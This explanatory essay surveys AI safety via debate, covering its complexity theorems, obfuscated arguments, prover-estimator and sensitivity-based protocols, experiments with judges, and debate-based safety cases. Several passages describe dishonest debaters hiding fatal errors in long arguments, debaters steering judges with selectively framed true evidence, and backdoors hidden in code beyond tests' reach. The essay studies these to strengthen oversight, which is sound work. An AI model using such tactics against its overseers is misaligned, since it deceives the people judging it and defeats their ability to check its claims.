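*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue against each other in a zero-sum game. Both systems answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A person then decides which system said the most useful true things.

In their example, Alice and Bob are asked where to go on vacation, and Alice answers Alaska while Bob answers Bali. Alice objects that the passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes two weeks. The judge sees only one line of argument, which each debater has chosen as its strongest, instead of a full comparison of the two places. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say experiments must settle whether this holds in any particular setting.

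"AI Safety via Debate" replaces the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm to see how much a judge could learn. If Alice makes one statement and the algorithm checks it, the algorithm can decide any problem in NP. If Bob may reply, Alice wins only if she has a statement that survives every reply. Each further exchange adds another "there is a statement such that for every reply", and with polynomially many exchanges the algorithm can decide any problem in PSPACE. Unlike Shamir's theorem, this result still holds if the judge consults a black box.

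A disputed computation shows how the judge can decide with so little work. Suppose a program runs for 1,048,576 steps and Alice makes a false claim about its final memory contents.

1. Alice must state the contents after step 524,288, halfway through.
2. Bob has run the program himself. If Alice's statement about the midpoint is wrong, he disputes the first half. If it is right, her error must lie in the second half, so he disputes that.
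3. They repeat this on the disputed half. After 20 rounds the disputed stretch is a single step. Alice has given the correct contents before it and the wrong contents after it.
4. The judge carries out that one step and sees that Alice is wrong.

If Alice's claim is true, she can state the correct contents every time, and the final step will pass the check whatever Bob chooses. Doubling the length of the computation adds only one round, so 100 rounds would be enough for 2^100 steps.

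The judge could handle those 100 rounds, but Bob couldn't, because he has to know the contents of memory at the midpoint to choose the right half, and no physical computer can run 2^100 steps. The theorem assumes optimal play, which here means debaters with unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues describe these results as analogies and do not expect practical learning algorithms to reach all of PSPACE.

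### Flaws that neither debater can find

In 2020, Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, reported on debates in which people played all the roles and argued about physics problems. Dishonest debaters found many tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. For instance, debaters used ambiguous words and chose the meaning later, so the new rules let an opponent question a saved copy of the debater who had made the statement. (In experiments with people, somebody has to act the part of the copy.)

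After every change, a dishonest debater could still build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. To do this, the debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong, then argues that it supports their answer. After enough repetitions, the debater has either a true claim to defend or a collection of false ones that they may assume.

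Barnes and Christiano illustrate this **obfuscated argument** with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is known to be composite but has never been factored. The dishonest debater claims that it is prime because it has no prime factor below some number X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but can't say which without making progress towards factoring the number. If the debate keeps narrowing the range, the judge will almost always end up with one that contains no factor.

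They don't think this example would fool anyone for long, since a judge could learn to distrust arguments that depend on factoring. In the physics debates, however, the honest arguments were also long and failed if one step was wrong. To favour the honest side, a judge often had to be at least 99% sure about a single step. A dishonest debater facing a sound argument can say that there must be an error somewhere, just as an honest debater does when facing an obfuscated one.

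In the latent knowledge game, obfuscation kept an inspector from seeing how the human simulator worked. Here the argument is visible, and only the location of the error is hidden, possibly even from the debater who made it. The debater therefore needs no cryptography or secret to use such an argument.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate with limited debaters can be trusted only where a random search would find a flaw, either because the argument is small or because it stays valid unless many of its steps are wrong. They believed many important decisions have no argument of either kind.

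### Writing the whole argument down

Later theorists repaired the definition by limiting the honest debater's computation. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues modelled human judgement as an oracle that answers yes or no to any question. Debaters consult the oracle by predicting what a person would say, but the judge consults it by asking a real person, so only the judge's queries take human time.

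A debate is **doubly efficient** if the honest debater runs in polynomial time and the judge does far less work than that, while the dishonest debater may have unlimited computing power. The main theorem for a fixed oracle covers any problem that a program can decide in T steps with the oracle's help. The honest debater needs time proportional to T log T, and the judge needs a constant number of human judgements.

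In the protocol, Alice writes out every step of the computation and Bob names one step that he thinks is wrong. The judge checks only that step. Bob can find any error, because checking a million written steps takes him about a million operations. If the task is to draft a long legal contract, a human judge might read only a few sentences of it.

People also disagree with one another, so a second version gives the oracle a probability of answering yes. Suppose Alice is reviewing studies of caffeine and learning, and excludes one because she estimates that three quarters of raters would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob challenges her estimate, the judge asks raters and checks it against the share who find a clear flaw. Small errors in such estimates could add up over a long computation. The theorem therefore assumes that changing every oracle probability by at most some amount changes the probability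 of the final answer by at most K times that amount. The number of human judgements grows with K² but not with T.

A constant number of human ratings can still be large. With the constants printed in the protocol, a challenge when K is 1 requires about 20 million ratings. The researchers weren't trying to make the constants small, and the version they checked in the proof assistant Lean has different ones.

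This repair prevents obfuscated arguments by removing the recursion that made them possible, but it requires Alice to produce a complete argument that people could check themselves, given enough patience. The theorem doesn't cover anything an AI knows but cannot justify in an argument of that length.

### Betting on where the flaw is

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) brought the recursion back but changed Bob's task. He now only has to say how likely each of Alice's subclaims is to be true, instead of finding her error.

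1. Alice answers the question yes or no. Bob gives a probability that the true answer is yes, and Alice receives a small reward if a random draw with that probability agrees with her.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the question into q subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims. The protocol draws one combination and works out what it implies for the question above.
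4. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the procedure repeats with Bob's probability for it. In the last round, human judgement takes the place of Bob's estimates.

Suppose Alice's argument has eight subclaims, and exactly one is false, but neither player knows which. Bob gives each a 1/8 chance of being the false one. Alice must now pick a subclaim on which Bob is badly wrong, but she will probably pick a true one, where his estimate is off by only 1/8. If she obfuscates again at the next level, his estimate there will be off by only 1/64.

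But Bob could treat an honest argument the same way, by casting slight doubt on every subclaim until the conclusion looks improbable. The protocol therefore protects only arguments that are **ρ-stable**. Suppose the correct answers to the subclaims are changed at random, each with probability at most ε. The argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion then changes with probability at most ρε, even if the changes are correlated. If the conclusion needs all q subclaims to be true, changing one chosen at random always overturns it, although each subclaim changes with probability only 1/q, so ρ is q. If it needs only a majority and two thirds of the subclaims are true, at least a quarter of the true ones must change to overturn it, so ρ is about 4.

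The theorem gives two guarantees for an argument with d levels. First, an honest Alice who can answer every subclaim of a stable argument earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever Bob does. Second, for every strategy Alice might use, some Bob not enormously larger than she is can limit her average reward to about 1/ρ^(d+1) times the fraction of questions she answers correctly. Only the first guarantee requires stability. If the only honest argument is unstable, Alice loses with it, so the protocol rejects some true answers but does not reward false ones.

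The phrase "not enormously larger" depends on q being small, because the bound on Bob's size contains the factor 2^(3q). This factor is about 17 million for eight subclaims and about 10^89 for 99.

The first preprint's main theorem was wrong because it defined stability through conditional probabilities. Three theorists from outside the original group, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, found the error, corrected it and joined the paper as coauthors. Outsiders make similar use of definitions in cryptography.

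### Sensitivity as the limit

The same three then worked with Jonah Brown-Cohen on a simpler protocol. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) noticed in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that stability is the same as *fractional block sensitivity*, a quantity that complexity theorists already used to study how many parts of an input an algorithm must read.

Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob can compute the sensitivity of her argument, and she loses immediately if it exceeds an agreed limit ρ. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities from the same calculation, and the debate continues on that subclaim until it reaches a claim that a person can judge.

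Suppose Alice claims that most of 99 papers support a theory, and says that 66 do. If her claim is false, at least 17 of the 66 must be misdescribed, so checking one of the 66 at random finds a false subclaim at least 26% of the time. If she says that only 50 do, one false subclaim is enough to change the majority, and the chance of finding it may be as low as 2%. The table covers an argument that has this form at each of five levels, with 99 subclaims per claim and about 9.5 billion claims at the bottom.

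| Form of the argument | ρ | Smallest chance that one debate catches a lie |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 99 subclaims must be true | 99 | 1 in 9.5 billion |
| Majority, with 50 said to be true | 50 | 1 in 312 million |
| Majority, with 66 said to be true | 3.9 | 1 in 880 |
| Majority, with all 99 said to be true | 2 | 1 in 30 |

In the third row, about 4,100 debates would catch a lie with 99% probability, and each ends with one human judgement. The guarantee holds for every question, whereas the previous protocol's held only on average. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had expected otherwise, writing in the prover-estimator paper that they believed an average-case analysis was necessary. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy, whatever the other does.

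Li and colleagues also prove that nobody can do much better without new assumptions. If every step of an argument has sensitivity at least ρ, and Bob and the judge treat human judgement as a black box, then together they must consult it about ρ^d times to tell truth from falsehood reliably. The count includes Bob's predictions of what people would say, and the proof assumes that no two claims at the bottom correspond to the same question. The result proves, in this model, Barnes and Christiano's informal claim from 2020 that only small or robust arguments could be trusted.

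### Other theorists' use of the model

An early formal paper, *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), modelled the 2018 proposal to study when debate rewards honest answers. The original researchers have been involved in much of the theory since then, but in 2026 others began to dispute the model's assumptions.

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate needs two systems of equal ability, at least one of them truthful, and they return to a single prover. Another group had shown that no single-prover proof can work for every computation that consults an oracle, because the result may depend on every one of the oracle's answers. Chen and colleagues therefore assume a computation whose result stays the same if at most a fraction ε of the answers change. The verifier can then spot-check roughly 1/ε of the answers, provided the prover is limited to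 polynomial time. They also give a separate protocol for oracles with a simple algebraic structure.

Li and colleagues point out that robustness in this sense implies a bounded version of the sensitivity in the debate protocol, though the two frameworks cover different problems. Two groups with different protocols needed nearly the same condition, which suggests that the need for it comes from the problem and not only from the rules of one protocol. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) describes a different approach, in which the verifier can return the prover to an earlier point in the conversation.

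*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that a judge can decide a debate about a circuit of s gates by reading log₂ s + 3 bits, or 23 bits for about a million gates. Alice writes down the value of every gate, Bob writes the 20-bit address of a faulty one, and the judge reads the address, the gate's value and its two inputs. Proving that some explicit problems require slightly more reading than this would improve the best known lower bounds on circuit size, a central question in complexity theory. But the debaters again have unlimited computing power, so the result doesn't bear on obfuscated arguments.

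### Experiments with judges

The first experiment, by Irving and colleagues, used images of handwritten digits. Two agents argued over which digit an image showed by revealing pixels to the judge, a classifier that could see only a few. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%, and with four, from 48.2% to 85.2%. The agents could choose misleading pixels but could not falsify them, an advantage the judge doesn't have when agents debate in words.

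Experiments with debate in natural language have had mixed results. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes two previous experiments that used questions about short stories. Debate did not help in the first, where the judge could look at the story for a short time. It helped in the second, where the judge could not read the story at all but could ask questions and decide when to stop. The 2024 paper reports that judges became more accurate when the debaters were trained against copies of themselves.

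*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) is less encouraging for plans to save human time. Its debaters argued for assigned statements over three rounds and were not allowed to concede. People corrected their judgements, but weaker AI judges did not. In 2018, Irving and colleagues had expected models trained to predict human verdicts to judge most debates, because they thought judging was easier than debating. If weak models can't use a debate to correct their judgements, developers will need stronger judges, which are harder to trust.

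### Would training and human judges cooperate?

The theorems describe what good players would do, but training may not produce good players. The proof for prover-estimator debate uses the true answers to construct a good Bob, so it shows that he exists without giving developers a way to find him. Brown-Cohen and colleagues reply that developers can tell whether training succeeded, because Alice's average reward would fall below a known threshold if it had not. This check works only if Bob has been trained well, since Alice could also score highly against a poor estimator.

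The newer protocol eases this problem because Bob's strategy is an explicit calculation. He needs to understand how Alice's subclaims support her conclusion, but he doesn't need to know whether they are true. Alice still has to learn from rare defeats, perhaps one in 880 in the example above. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that learning should be at the centre of any research on scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems by people less capable than the systems.

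Mistakes by the judge are a problem even when the players are perfect. In the models with an oracle, human judgement is correct by definition. The version with probabilities allows raters to disagree, but if most of them share a misconception, the protocol returns it. Chen and colleagues suggest rephrasing a question or taking the majority answer from several people, which helps only when their errors are independent. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues listed how to handle an oracle that is wrong on some questions as an open problem, and the 2025 paper still lists systematic human error as future work.

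A debate can also do harm while reaching the right verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that a debater may present true evidence in a way that steers the judge's interpretation. The security game has no losing condition for such steering because it scores only the answer.

Stability may be the most important condition to check, because the lower bound shows that better rules alone cannot remove the need for it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider it a natural requirement. They argue that when every step involves imprecise human judgement, people should distrust a conclusion that one wrong step would overturn. They hope that questions will divide into those settled by a large body of evidence, which are stable, and those that need exact reasoning, such as mathematics, where debaters could supply proofs for a computer to check.

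That is convincing for a review of drug trials, but less so for the questions that worry people about misaligned AI. The claim "This program contains no hidden backdoor" is false if even one part of the program is harmful. Tests can add evidence, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest in an example about code review, but an attacker who knows the tests can hide a backdoor in a part they don't cover. The protocol would then reject honest code along with dishonest code, which is safe but wasteful, and developers under competitive pressure might relax the limit on ρ.

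### A safety case that is not yet strong

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which Geoffrey Irving co-wrote at the UK AI Security Institute, sets out how debate could support one. It breaks a claim about a system's safety into subclaims, explains why they are adequate and lists considerations that could defeat them. The argument would need support from experiments as well as the theorems. The sketch concludes that its argument is "not strong with current techniques", but the sketch became the basis of the alignment part of the institute's research agenda.

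*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases in general for departing from practice in safety-critical industries. Engineers in those industries use a safety case to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life, whereas alignment safety cases mostly justify a finished system just before deployment. This criticism applies less to debate than to tests of a finished model, because debate is a training method and its assumptions could guide design from the start. For example, a developer could measure how sensitive its systems' arguments are before relying on a protocol that needs them to be stable.
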